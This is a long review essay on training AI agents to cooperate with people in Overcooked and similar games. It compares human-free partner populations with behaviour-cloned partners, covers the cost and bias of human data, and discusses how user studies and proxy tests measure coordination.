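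The smaller amount of data was a disadvantage only for methods that used it. Even so, Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable loss of performance in their clones, which did better in the same three kitchens as in 2019 and worse in the same two. The clones also didn't need the rule that made them take a random action when stuck. This is somewhat reassuring, but a clone's score is an imperfect measure of its quality. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that had only memorised its recordings would match the human score exactly.

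A bad clone can worsen the agent that trains with it. In an experiment with simulated people, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary clones on a collection of 40 different kitchens, without hand-chosen summaries of each situation. The clones never completed a delivery when paired with copies of themselves, and agents trained with them did worse than self-play agents. When the researchers started the clones from near-optimal play instead, the agents trained with them did best in almost every test kitchen. The 2021 clone cannot have been as poor as those ordinary clones, since the agent trained with it beat self-play, but it could still have been poor enough to limit the agent's performance.

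The training may also have differed. Carroll and colleagues had found that their agents did best when they began in self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Strouse and colleagues describe no such switch, and say that their methods differed only in the set of training partners. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it may have left out something that training with a clone needs.

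The largest imbalance, however, was in the number of partners, since the FCP agent trained with 96 and the cloned-partner agent with one. The study therefore changed both whether the partners came from human data and how many there were. If variety is what matters, as Strouse and colleagues argue, a single clone is a poor representative of human data.

Knott and colleagues had already tried a larger group in January 2021. They trained agents with 20 clones, fitted to the same recordings but from different seeds, and compared them with agents trained with the best single clone. The larger group raised both the average score and the share of robustness tests that the agents passed. To pass one of these tests, an agent has to respond sensibly to an awkward situation, such as a partner who has stopped moving. All the partners in this evaluation were artificial. Strouse and colleagues cite the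 finding and say that testing it with people would be interesting, but their study didn't include such an agent.

The same experiments also suggest that training partners can be too varied. Knott and colleagues built a second kind of partner by hand, a planner with adjustable human-like weaknesses such as slowness and short foresight. Training with 20 of these planners typically worked no better than training with one, and sometimes worked worse. The researchers weren't sure why, but suspected that the planners differed so much that the learning problem became too hard. A larger network and more training might have made it manageable.

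On this evidence, FCP clearly beat an agent trained with one clone made from very little data. It was still unclear how FCP would compare with an agent trained with either a varied group of clones or one clone fitted to three times as many recordings.

### What the method assumes

Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that FCP requires a known, fixed reward and that they had tested it in only one game. In Overcooked, people and agents share the obvious goal of delivering soup. But if the reward poorly describes how people approach a task, agents that learn from it alone may be poor partners, and adding more of them would not obviously help.

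The researchers also chose the population by hand, which takes time and lets their assumptions influence the result. In this game 32 training runs were enough, but a more complex game might need an unrealistic number to cover the strategies people use. They suggested looking for ways to generate varied partners automatically.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) trained its own FCP agent and paired it with four scripted Overcooked partners, each with a distinct style of play. On average over the four, the agent put no onions into pots and only collected and served soup. In every training run, it scored zero with at least one partner. This is much worse than the 8.6 deliveries with untrained partners in 2021, and the gap may partly reflect differences between the two versions of the method. But an agent whose training partners usually fetch the onions has little reason to learn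 to fetch them itself. *PopGen* addresses this by having a language model describe different styles of play and write a program for each.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports a related weakness in a different game, where FCP agents did worse when the test partners came from a different procedure. The results are preliminary and did not involve human players.

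Researchers who work on human models accepted the main result but did not accept that human data had become unnecessary. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, who co-authored the 2019 study and commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, contrasted training an agent for the actual task, such as playing with people, with training a robust agent on a broader task that should include the actual one. FCP takes the second approach. Shah objected that an FCP agent will not learn the particular quirks of human play, which an agent trained with a human model could in theory use to work more efficiently.

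Yang and colleagues made a similar point in 2022, arguing that training without human data will fall short on any task that depends on the particular mistakes people make. Overcooked may not be such a task, if people's main weakness in it is slowness. Overcooked would then suit FCP, and success there would be little evidence that FCP works on tasks where people make more distinctive mistakes.

Both sides saw a case for combining the two approaches. Shah suggested training the agent broadly and then fine-tuning it on the specific task. Strouse and colleagues thought that combining FCP's variety with a clone's human-like play might produce even better partners.

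## What human play costs to collect and whom it represents

Strouse and colleagues avoided human training data partly to save money and effort. They called collecting it "onerous and expensive", although they had recorded only 25 games for their own clones. At the rates researchers now pay participants, 25 games would cost about $100. Human data can be expensive for other tasks, but in Overcooked the bigger problems are that the recordings come from a narrow group of people and cover few of the situations an agent will meet.

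### How much play researchers recorded

Collections of human Overcooked games are small, but far more human play exists for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which sets up a public test for Hanabi agents, uses games from Hanab Live, a website where enthusiasts play.

| Study | Task | Recorded games |
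|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Five Overcooked kitchens | 76 (12 to 17 per kitchen) |
| Knott and colleagues | Four new Overcooked kitchens | 118 (28 to 31 per kitchen) |
| Strouse and colleagues | Five Overcooked kitchens | 25 (5 per kitchen) |
| Liang and colleagues | Overcooked | 20 to 50 |
| *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* | Hanabi | 101,096 with two players, 46,525 with three |

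The games from 2019 and 2021 each lasted about 1,200 time steps. Liang and colleagues based their figure, the amount of data they assume a researcher will have, on the 2019 recordings.

Researchers still rely on those recordings. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues used them to build human proxies, and counted 12 to 19 games per kitchen in the published data. They fit the proxies to about 30% of the games, so they had three games for the Forced Coordination proxy.

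Reinforcement learning uses far more play than the recorded human games provide. Carroll and colleagues trained their population-based agents for 5 to 11 million simulated steps each, Strouse and colleagues used a billion, and Zhang and colleagues used 3 billion. In Strouse and colleagues' 2021 study, the clone used for training learned from about 15,000 steps of recorded games, so its partner trained for roughly 67,000 simulated steps for every recorded one.

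This ratio overstates the shortage. The recordings are needed only to train the clone to act as people do, and the clone can then play as many games as the agent needs. Without a clone, a person would have to play all billion steps. At 300 steps a minute, that would take about 55,600 hours and cost roughly $1.1 million at recent rates of pay.

### What the play would cost

In the 2021 test with people, participants received $4.00 plus an average bonus of $6.74 for a session of about 31 minutes, or $20.65 an hour. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $19.46 an hour in 2026. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) paid less, at $12 an hour plus a bonus of up to $2, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gave participants a $10 gift card for about an hour.

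These rates allow a rough estimate of what the recordings cost. If the 2019 pairs played at the speed of the later user study, 400 steps a minute, each game took three minutes and the 76 games took 7.6 hours of people's time, counting both players. Participants also need time for instructions and questions. In the 2021 test, they were paid for 31.2 minutes and played for 20, so the estimates below multiply playing time by 1.56. They use the 2021 rate of pay for both sets of recordings.

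| | Paid time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recordings, 76 games (estimate) | 11.9 hours | $245 |
| 2021 recordings, 25 games (estimate) | 5.2 hours | $107 |
| 2021 test of agents, 114 people | 59.3 hours | $1,224 |
| 2026 test of agents, 73 people | About 41 hours | $803 |

The estimates leave out the recruitment platform's fees and any games the researchers paid for but discarded. But even if the 2019 team had discarded half its games, the bill would have been about $490.

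Testing agents with people took several times as much human play as recording the training data, and methods that train without human data need these tests too. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that such tests are expensive and used artificial partners to choose which agents to test with people. Their test still produced 2,280 games and 684,000 steps of human play, about 11 times as much as they had recorded for cloning.

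In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model to forecast an agent's next three actions and showed the forecasts to the agent's human partner. They also judged human data too expensive to collect for training, but then recruited 87 people to test the model. The 860 usable games contained about 344,000 steps of human play, nearly twice as many as the 2019 recordings.

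Human-free training also needs more computing. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partners before training their FCP agent. Each of these 33 runs used one graphics processor (GPU) for at least three days, for a total of at least 99 GPU-days. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, 99 GPU-days cost nearly $2,400. The cloned-partner agent needed only one such run and half of the $107 worth of recordings. Simulation has become much faster since then. Zhang and colleagues ran about 30,000 steps a second on one GPU, enough to complete 3 billion steps in a little over a day.

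Human play costs more to collect when a method needs new recordings for every task. The 2019 recordings cost about $50 per kitchen, so covering the 100 extra kitchens in which Zhang and colleagues tested their agents would cost about $5,000. Yang and colleagues drew their kitchens from a set of about 10 trillion, far too many to record. Skilled players are also harder to find. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) gave testers who finished their games gift cards worth $40 or $80, and the experts among them had each already played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

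### Recruitment, software, ethics and privacy

Collecting human play is perhaps more onerous than expensive. To record two people playing together, researchers have to get both online at once, and they lose that game's data if either leaves early. Testing an agent is easier to arrange because it usually takes only one person at a time.

Most of the other work is the same whether people play to provide training data or to test agents. Carroll and colleagues built a web interface to record pairs of people playing. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also had to build one, just to test its agents with people. The test platform in *NestRL* (2026) ran the game at ten frames a second and logged what participants did. Its consent page explained the pay, the confidentiality and data protection rules, and the right to withdraw.

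Tests with people also go through ethics review. An independent committee at DeepMind reviewed the 2021 study and found minimal risk to participants. A team that already has approval, consent forms and a working website for its tests could record some training games with relatively little extra work.

Strouse and colleagues also mentioned possible privacy concerns about human training data. Training without human data reduces how much personal data a project holds but doesn't eliminate it, since they still recorded how people played in their own test and collected their age, gender and comments. The privacy risk is small in Overcooked, where a recording contains little more than key presses. Zhang and colleagues hope household robots will eventually use this research, and the risk would be much greater there because the recordings would show people in their own homes.

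### Who the players were

Carroll and colleagues removed low-scoring games before fitting their clones. The thresholds were 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring, 160 in Forced Coordination and 180 in Counter Circuit. Each soup was worth 20 points, so a pair had to deliver at least 8 to 14 soups, depending on the kitchen, for its game to be kept.

The researchers set the thresholds at roughly what one person could score alone. This is a reasonable way to find pairs in which someone wasn't trying, although solo scores can't explain the threshold for Forced Coordination, where nobody can deliver a soup alone. But filtering by score also removes pairs who tried and played badly. In the 2021 study, adding unskilled partners to the training population more than doubled the FCP agent's score with the human proxy, so the filter may have removed some of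 the most useful examples.

Knott and colleagues also removed low-scoring games, using rules meant to detect whether both players were engaged. Both teams recruited through Mechanical Turk.

Later studies mostly used Prolific to recruit people to test their agents, and often restricted who could take part. Strouse and colleagues accepted only US residents who had completed at least 20 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 95%. Participants in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* were all native English speakers living in the United States. All 25 participants in *NestRL* spoke fluent English, and six had never played Overcooked. Liang and colleagues warn that people on Prolific may not represent the wider population, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that their participants were representative.

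These restrictions matter for both kinds of training. An agent trained with recordings can pick up the habits of a particular group, and testing it with people from the same group won't show whether those habits are a problem elsewhere. An agent trained without human data doesn't pick up those habits in training, but a successful test is still weak evidence of how it would play with people outside the group tested. None of these studies compared players from different countries, so it's unclear how much nationality affects play in such a simple game. Experience probably matters more. When Zhang and colleagues used their agent's internal state to estimate its human partners' skill, the estimates loosely matched the experience with the game that partners reported.

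A clone can also misrepresent the people who did take part. Knott and colleagues considered fitting a separate clone to each person, but they could not get enough play from each. Pooling everyone's games mixes their habits. Suppose half the players always fill the top pot and half always fill the bottom one. A clone with no memory of its earlier choices may pick a pot afresh each time, which none of the players does.

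The Hanabi collection is thousands of times larger, but its sample is also biased. Every game follows the H-group conventions, a set of strategies developed by players on the site. The games still vary in style, but an agent wouldn't learn from more of them how a family that doesn't know these conventions gives hints. Most of the games also have only two players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* notes that the standard two-player version isn't especially popular among advanced players, many of whom mostly play with people they know.

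All these recordings show people playing with other people, not with an AI agent. Someone playing with the agent may test its limits or learn to work around its habits, and may play differently by the end of a session. Carroll and colleagues suggested recording people playing with the current agent, refitting the clone to those games and then retraining the agent. Each round would need new recordings, but researchers could get some of them from the tests they already run.

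### How a clone fails outside its data

Behaviour cloning teaches a model what to do in situations that the recorded players reached. If the clone makes a move that none of them made, it may end up in a situation the recordings don't cover. Its next move is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it further from the situations in its training data.

Rare mistakes can therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose that on each step a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering an unfamiliar situation from which it never recovers. In a 400-step game, this will happen about a third of the time, and across all games the clone will spend an average of about 70 steps lost. If it recovered after one step each time, the average would be 0.4 steps.

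Training an agent with the clone can make this worse. Yang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which favors whatever raises the score, gives the agent an incentive to exploit errors in the clone. The agent may learn to steer the game into situations where the clone helps in ways people wouldn't. It will then score higher in training than it does with people.

Knott and colleagues tested how well clones handle unusual situations, using the same robustness tests they gave their agents. Some tests began with an odd arrangement of objects, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others gave the clone an awkward partner, such as one that blocked the onion dispenser. The rest required memory, because the clone could tell only from earlier steps that its partner had stopped playing or was acting at random. The researchers also ran the tests on planners they had built by hand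 to imitate people.

| | Clones | Hand-built planners |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual situations | 21% | 81% |
| Awkward partners | 45% | 74% |
| Awkward partners, memory needed | 29% | 53% |
| Average score in ordinary games | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The clones did almost as well as the planners in ordinary games but failed far more of the tests. So a clone can look adequate on average but still give an agent very poor practice for unusual situations.

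### Making a few games go further

One remedy is to train the agent with several clones. Knott and colleagues found that training with 20 clones worked better than training with the best single one, both in ordinary games and in the robustness tests. For each of the four new kitchens, they split the recordings into two groups with similar average scores and fitted all 20 clones to the first. The agents had a memory, so they could work out during a game which clone they were playing with.

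For the ordinary games, the researchers paired each agent with 20 new partners, 10 of them clones fitted to the second group of recordings and 10 hand-built planners. None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the robustness tests.

The 20 clones contain no more information about people than one clone does, since they all learned from the same games. They probably agree in situations that the recordings cover and differ in others. This would make it harder for the agent to rely on any one clone's errors, which may be why using 20 clones helps. But it doesn't reduce sampling bias, because all 20 imitate the same group of people.

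Yang and colleagues tried to get more out of each recording. A new neural network normally starts with random weights, so a clone has to learn how to cook and how people cook from the same few games. Their method, the Optimal Behavior Prior, separates the two:

1. Train an agent by self-play across many kitchens until it cooks almost perfectly.
2. Copy its weights into the human model.
3. Continue training that model on recorded play, and stop when its predictions for held-out games begin to get worse.

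The model then only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from a near-perfect cook, for example by being slower. The researchers also tried training only the last layer of the network during the third step.

The researchers replaced real people in their experiment with a simulated person whose settings they fitted to human data or chose by hand. This let them compare each model with the exact behaviour it was supposed to imitate. The simulated person played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and the researchers used half of these games for training. They tested the models in five other kitchens, chosen to range from the easiest to the hardest.

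The ordinary clones never delivered a soup, while clones that started from the self-play weights came much closer to the simulated person's score. Yet both kinds of clone predicted the simulated person's actions almost equally well. The ordinary clones did so mainly by giving a high probability to waiting, which is what people do in about 55% of time steps.

A clone can predict people reasonably well and still be useless at cooking. Prediction loss is the average of −log(probability given to the action taken), so lower is better. A model that gives all six actions the same probability has a loss of 1.79. One that always gives waiting 55% and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 1.41, even though it has learned nothing about making soup.

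The agents that trained with these improved clones did best in almost every test kitchen, though some margins were small. In most kitchens, they also matched or beat agents that had trained only in that kitchen with human data from it.

The method still needs to be tested with real people. The human model may keep the self-play agent's own conventions wherever the recordings don't correct them. The researchers suggest trying starting points closer to human behaviour.

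Liang and colleagues combined a small human dataset with a large artificial one. They first trained a model on games between artificial agents with varied styles, so that it learned to represent each player's style as a short list of numbers. They then trained it further on human games, used it to work out the human players' average style, and sampled new training partners with styles near that average.

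*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides a standard test of what researchers can do with little data. Its organisers released only 3,079 of their 147,621 games, about 2%, for entrants to train on. They built human proxies from the full collection, and each entrant registers in advance to play 1,000 games with them. Entrants can also choose to predict what people did in games the organisers have kept private. Because all entrants have the same small dataset and face the same proxies, their results should show how well each method uses the data.

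### Designers' choices in artificial populations

An artificial population has no sampling bias in the usual sense, but researchers still have to decide which partners go into it. Strouse and colleagues included partners that had learned nothing. Wang and colleagues assumed that people have at least basic skill, so they chose partners whose scores were 35%, 70% and 100% of the best version's. Both choices are guesses about people, and neither team based its guess on a measurement of its future participants' skill.

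Wang and colleagues used these artificial partners to train their forecasting model. When the agents played with people instead, the forecasts of the agents' actions were less accurate in 7 of 10 combinations of agent and kitchen, with the largest drop from 76% to 60%. People had evidently created situations that the artificial partners had not. The forecasts still raised scores in four of the five kitchens.

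Choosing partners by hand doesn't necessarily help. Knott and colleagues first fitted their planners to human data, but the planners came out too alike. They then adjusted the settings by hand to make the planners more varied, and played against several of them to check that they still seemed human. On average, agents that trained with these planners did worse than agents that trained with randomly set ones. Agents that trained with clones did better than both, even when the researchers increased the number of hand-chosen planners to 500.

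Automatic methods can also leave gaps in the range of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently eight partners behaved after Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) training, which rewards partners for behaving differently from one another. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the two most similar partners in Forced Coordination scored only 0.005, so the population effectively had fewer than eight distinct partners.

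Liang and colleagues found a more serious gap in a kitchen where players could make either onion or tomato soup. They used a method called CoMeDi to create partners with different conventions, but none ever used tomatoes. When one player makes onion soup and the other makes tomato soup, they can ruin the game beyond recovery, and CoMeDi tends not to put such incompatible partners in the same population. The resulting agents never learned to use tomatoes and did poorly with people, who were free to choose either soup.

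## Later tests of artificial partners with people, and what they measured

FCP's partners differed only in their random seeds and how long they had trained. Researchers have since built populations whose members differ by design, and have tested several of these populations with people. Most of these tests compared artificial populations with each other and did not include agents trained on human play.

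### Five ways to vary the partners

- MEP gives partners a bonus for actions that the rest of the population rarely takes. The final agent then practises most with the partners it does worst with.
- Hidden-utility self-play (HSP), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives partners private goals of their own, on the assumption that people have biases too.
- CoMeDi, also from 2023, rewards each new partner for scoring badly with the existing ones, so that the population contains conventions that don't mix.
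- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE) keeps adding agents to the population. Each new agent trains mostly with the members that are hardest to coordinate with, and partly with its own copy.
- State blocking penalises partners for coming close to certain situations, such as being in a particular part of the kitchen, so they have to find another way to cook.

### The studies and what they left out

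Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed COLE in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, the largest of these studies. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested four existing populations and did not propose a new one.

| Study | People | Kitchens | Result with people | Agent trained on human play? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 130 | The five standard ones | COLE scored highest in three, about level in Cramped Room and just behind MEP in Coordination Ring | No |
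| *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* | 40 | The five standard ones | State blocking scored highest in all five | No cloned-partner agent |
| Biswas and colleagues | 31 | Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination | COLE scored highest in the first, HSP in the second | No |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30 | Three, each with one or two people | The new method significantly beat both rivals in two of six settings | No |

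CoMeDi is missing from the table because none of the four studies included it. Liang and colleagues tested it with people, alongside agents that had learned from human play.

One of the seven agents in the state-blocking study was GAMMA, Liang and colleagues' method, which can learn styles of play from either artificial or human games. The study treats GAMMA as a method that needs no human data, so this was presumably the version that learns from artificial games.

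These results show that some artificial populations prepare agents for people better than others do, but they can't show whether recordings of people would have helped further. The newer methods wouldn't necessarily beat the cloned-partner agent, even though they beat FCP and FCP beat that agent in 2021, because the later studies built their own versions of FCP. In the state-blocking study, FCP's partners came from 10 self-play runs, saved after 10, 20 and 30 million steps. None was untrained, although Strouse and colleagues had found that FCP did far worse without its less skilled partners. A better clone than the one from 2021 might also have kept pace with the newer methods.

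Even the ranking of the artificial methods is uncertain. MEP scored higher than FCP with people in both of Biswas and colleagues' kitchens. FCP did better than MEP in four kitchens in the state-blocking study, but that comparison paired agents from separate training runs with each other instead of with people, and it gave MEP a population of only four.

### COLE and state blocking with people

In the COLE study, each student played two one-minute games in every kitchen, one with COLE and one with a comparison agent chosen at random for that student. The comparison agents were trained with self-play, population-based training, FCP or MEP, so only about 32 students played with each type. COLE scored highest in Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. In Cramped Room, all the agents except the self-play one did about equally well.

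Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and excluded 18 for reasons such as leaving answers out or giving zero for everything. Students who gave only zeros may not have been paying attention, but they might also have strongly disliked both agents.

In the state-blocking study, each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for teamwork.

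To find out why the method works, the researchers removed one type of training partner at a time. In Counter Circuit, state-blocking agents from separate runs averaged 168 points when paired together. The average fell to 38 without the blocked partners in training, and to 69 without copies of the agent itself. An agent apparently needs practice with both partners that cook in odd ways and partners that play as it does.

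The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each kitchen but list only one set of values for each rival method. Some of the method's lead may therefore come from tuning.

### Two people and one machine

*Beyond Partner Diversity*, from May 2026, argues that training with varied partners isn't enough, especially for larger teams. A second person brings new habits, and the two people develop a way of working together that the agent has to fit into. No artificial population can cover all of this. An agent trained to cope with everyone may also settle into a safe routine that works tolerably with most teams but doesn't work very well with any of them.

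Delayed reward is also a problem. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, players have to pass onions along a chain before anyone can cook. Passing an onion earns nothing until several later steps succeed, so agents trained with two standard methods rarely discovered that it was useful. They scored 68% and 63% less than a simple hand-written passing routine.

The proposed method, Influence-Based Team Steering, has three stages:

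1. Train five artificial teams. They receive MEP's bonus for unusual behaviour, plus a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful within the next four steps.
2. Train a model to recognise which of the five teams a game in progress most resembles.
3. Train the final agent with a bonus whenever the game starts to look more like those of a high-scoring team.

For the third stage, each team m has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, and the model estimates the probability p(m) that the current game is that team's. The quality of the game is then

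Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

The bonus is half the rise in Q over the next ten steps, or zero if Q falls. Suppose a game looks 70% like a team with a quality of 0.2 and 30% like one with a quality of 0.9, so Q is 0.41. If the percentages are reversed ten steps later, Q is 0.69 and the bonus is 0.14.

The researchers tested this agent with 10 people who played alone with it and 20 who played in pairs. Everyone also played with an MEP agent and a GAMMA agent built on MEP's partners. The scores appear to include points for intermediate steps such as putting an onion in a pot, so they aren't comparable with scores elsewhere.

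| Setting with a significant difference | New method | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = .039) | 173.7 (p = .0039) |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = .035) | 423.0 (p = .035) |

With ten people, .0039 is the smallest p-value this test can give after correction for two comparisons, and it means that all ten scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA. The new agent did not significantly beat both rivals in any of the other four settings, but each comparison had only ten people or ten pairs, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

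The new agent kept MEP's diversity bonus, so the results support adding guidance to a varied population rather than replacing that variety. They don't show whether human recordings could have provided the same guidance. The researchers consider such recordings especially burdensome for larger teams, but they have released the 90 games their ten pairs played, which others could now use for training.

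The game also advanced only after every player had chosen an action. People could take as long as they liked, so an agent gained little from having learned to cope with slow partners.

### When a human proxy gives the wrong order

Human proxies are easy to test with, but they favour agents trained with cloned partners. Such an agent has already practised with a proxy's typical faults, such as standing still too often, while an agent trained without human data first encounters them in the test. Proxy tests are therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of training. This bias also makes it more impressive that FCP outperformed the cloned-partner agent when each was paired with the 2021 proxy.

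This bias disappears when no agent has trained with a clone, but tests with the proxy can still rank the agents in the wrong order. Biswas and colleagues tested the same four methods with a proxy and with people.

| Average score | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
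| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with the proxy but third with people, while COLE tied for last with the proxy and ranked first with people. FCP was last or tied for last every time, so the proxy did identify the weakest agent. With 31 participants, some of the reordering could be due to chance. But a researcher using the proxy to choose an agent for Counter Circuit would have picked HSP, which scored little more than half as much as COLE with people.

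Language models could also stand in for people in these tests. *Beyond Partner Diversity* had GPT-5-mini play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic teammate, choosing one action at a time. In the two-player Pipeline kitchen, the new agent beat MEP by 107% with these partners, but by only 16% with people and 16.5% with ordinary simulated partners. The language model greatly exaggerated the agent's lead, though this is only one kitchen.

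### People work around bad partners

People's ability to adapt had narrowed the gaps between agents in 2019, and it also affected the COLE study. In Coordination Ring, Li and colleagues noticed that the MEP agent always went anticlockwise. People soon learned to keep out of its way, and MEP scored slightly higher than COLE, which changed its route to suit the situation and ran into people more often. MEP did worse with partners that could not adapt in this way.

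In principle, people's adaptation to an agent can even reverse a ranking. In the invented loop-shaped kitchen, the adaptive agent scored 180 points and the agent that always walks clockwise scored 120 when half of all partners walked each way. But if people learn to follow the agent, the clockwise one scores 200 and the adaptive one still scores 180.

A test with partners who never adapt measures the average of V(π, μ) over the partners μ. As people get better at adapting to the agent, the result moves towards

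max V(π, μ), taken over all partners μ.

Self-play already optimises how well partners perform once they have practised together, so an agent trained that way could look poor in a first meeting and good after a week, and both results would be correct. A robot that helps a different stranger every day needs to do well in the first meeting, while one that stays with the same family might do better in the test after a week.

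A study's design affects how much people can adapt to an agent. The state-blocking researchers drew each method's agents from five training runs, so a person who had learned one agent's habits might not find them in the next agent of the same type. Li and colleagues gave each person only one game with an agent in each kitchen, but the agent kept the same hat colour, which made it easier to recognise.

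### Practice during the session

Players also get better at the game itself. Of Li and colleagues' 130 participants, 70 had never played Overcooked, and by the last kitchen they had played eight one-minute games plus a trial. An agent that always went second would have had the more experienced partner. The researchers therefore randomised the order of the two agents in each kitchen. They did not compare scores between kitchens, which came in a fixed order.

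Randomising the order is fair to the agents on average, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice. In the state-blocking study, a participant's last game came after 34 minutes of play with a series of artificial partners. The agent in that game had not played with the participant before, but the participant was by then used to working with machines. The average score therefore combines the first few awkward minutes with much more practised play. If some agents suit beginners and others suit experienced players, separate results for early and late games would be more informative.

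Practice before the test also matters. Participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* could practise as long as they wanted in Pipeline or Asymmetric Advantages, two of the three test kitchens.

### What people thought of the agents

At the end of the COLE study, participants compared COLE with the other agent they had played. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference and values above 0.5 mean a preference for COLE.

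| COLE compared with | Smoother cooperation | Preferred as a partner | Easier to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Population-based training | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Li and colleagues interpret values above 0.8 as a more than 80% probability that people think COLE will do better. But the values are averages of ratings on a seven-point scale, so they also depend on how strongly people felt. A value of 0.8 could mean that most people strongly preferred COLE or that everyone moderately preferred it.

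In Coordination Ring, participants rated MEP slightly above COLE and also scored slightly more when paired with it. The researchers call this preference a misconception, because MEP was only following a fixed route. That seems too dismissive given the scores, and people have good reason to like a partner whose next move they can predict.

Ratings and scores don't always agree, however, as the 2021 tests of the cloned-partner and population-play agents had shown. In the three-player games of 2026, people trusted their human teammate more than any of the machines, including the one that had raised the team's score.

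### Points without cooperation

Biswas and colleagues wanted to measure cooperation without relying on either points or opinions. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which become true afterwards. Two actions by different players i and j are interdependent if the earlier one makes the later one possible:

effects of j's action at time t ⊆ preconditions of i's action at time t + k.

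For example, if one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions are interdependent. The researchers call these actions constructive if the onion ends up in a soup and the players haven't simply passed it back and forth.

In Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, the score and the number of constructive pairs rose together (r = 0.81, p < .001). In Counter Circuit, where each player can work alone, the two measures were only weakly related (r = 0.19), so the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in cooperation. COLE, the best agent there, averaged 3.8 soups with people but only 1.9 constructive pairs.

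In Forced Coordination, the score tracks cooperation because the walls force the players to pass items to each other. Every soup requires four handovers, one for each of the three onions and one for the dish. Dividing the average scores by 20 gives the number of soups, and all four agents come within 2% of four constructive pairs per soup. The result from Counter Circuit is therefore more informative about the agents than this first correlation.

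The researchers also paired each agent with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter in Counter Circuit. MEP ignored 76% of the onions, COLE ignored 89%, and HSP and FCP ignored all of them. When paired with people in the same kitchen, the agents ignored between 70% (COLE) and 98% (FCP) of the items left for them. In Forced Coordination, they ignored about 37% to 41%.

These percentages probably overstate how often an agent turned down an offer. The measure counts any item on a counter that the other player could have used, and a person may put an onion down only to free their hands. It can also be reasonable for two cooks to pass few items, since they may prefer to fill separate pots. But Counter Circuit was designed so that passing items across the counter works better than carrying them, and an agent that never picks up a passed onion prevents its partner from using the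 better plan.

One possible remedy is to reward cooperation directly. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive pairs, FCP, MEP and HSP agents learned to form more of them, and their training scores hardly changed. They have not reported games between these agents and people. Such bonuses can easily go wrong. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, a simple bonus for handovers cut the average score in three-player Pipeline from 105 to 48, because some agents learned to swap items endlessly. The rule Biswas and colleagues set against passing items back and forth should at least prevent such swapping.

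### Partners with human limits

Two projects from October 2026 try to make artificial partners more like people without recording anyone's play for training. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* bases its partners on cognitive limits that psychologists have already measured. The task is a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls its side thrusters.

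Each simulated partner sees the craft about 80 to 110 milliseconds late, takes another 60 to 80 to press a key, and then waits 120 to 150 before it can start another action. Like people, it also misses small changes. People notice a change in speed only at roughly 7% to 11%, and a change in angle at about 4.5% to 8%. The researchers gave each of 45 partners its own values within these ranges and trained it to land as well as it could.

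To check whether the partners behaved like people, the researchers had 20 colleagues play alone and compared their play with the agents' on 22 features. On their measure, two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, while the limited partners were 4.12 from the people and ordinary agents were 7.41 from them. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, limited partners 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times.

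The partners still corrected a tilt faster than people did, taking 131 milliseconds on average compared with 286. They also left all the controls alone for less of the time, 31% compared with 45% for people. Ordinary agents matched people almost exactly on that measure, so the limits made the partners less like people in this respect.

An agent trained with the limited partners scored about the same as agents from FCP and population-based training when all were tested with artificial partners from families that none of them had trained with. We don't yet know whether it does better with people, because the main study, with 100 participants, was still to come. Each participant will play with all four kinds of agent, so the study will also show whether tests between artificial agents rank them in the same order as people do.

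### Partners written by a language model

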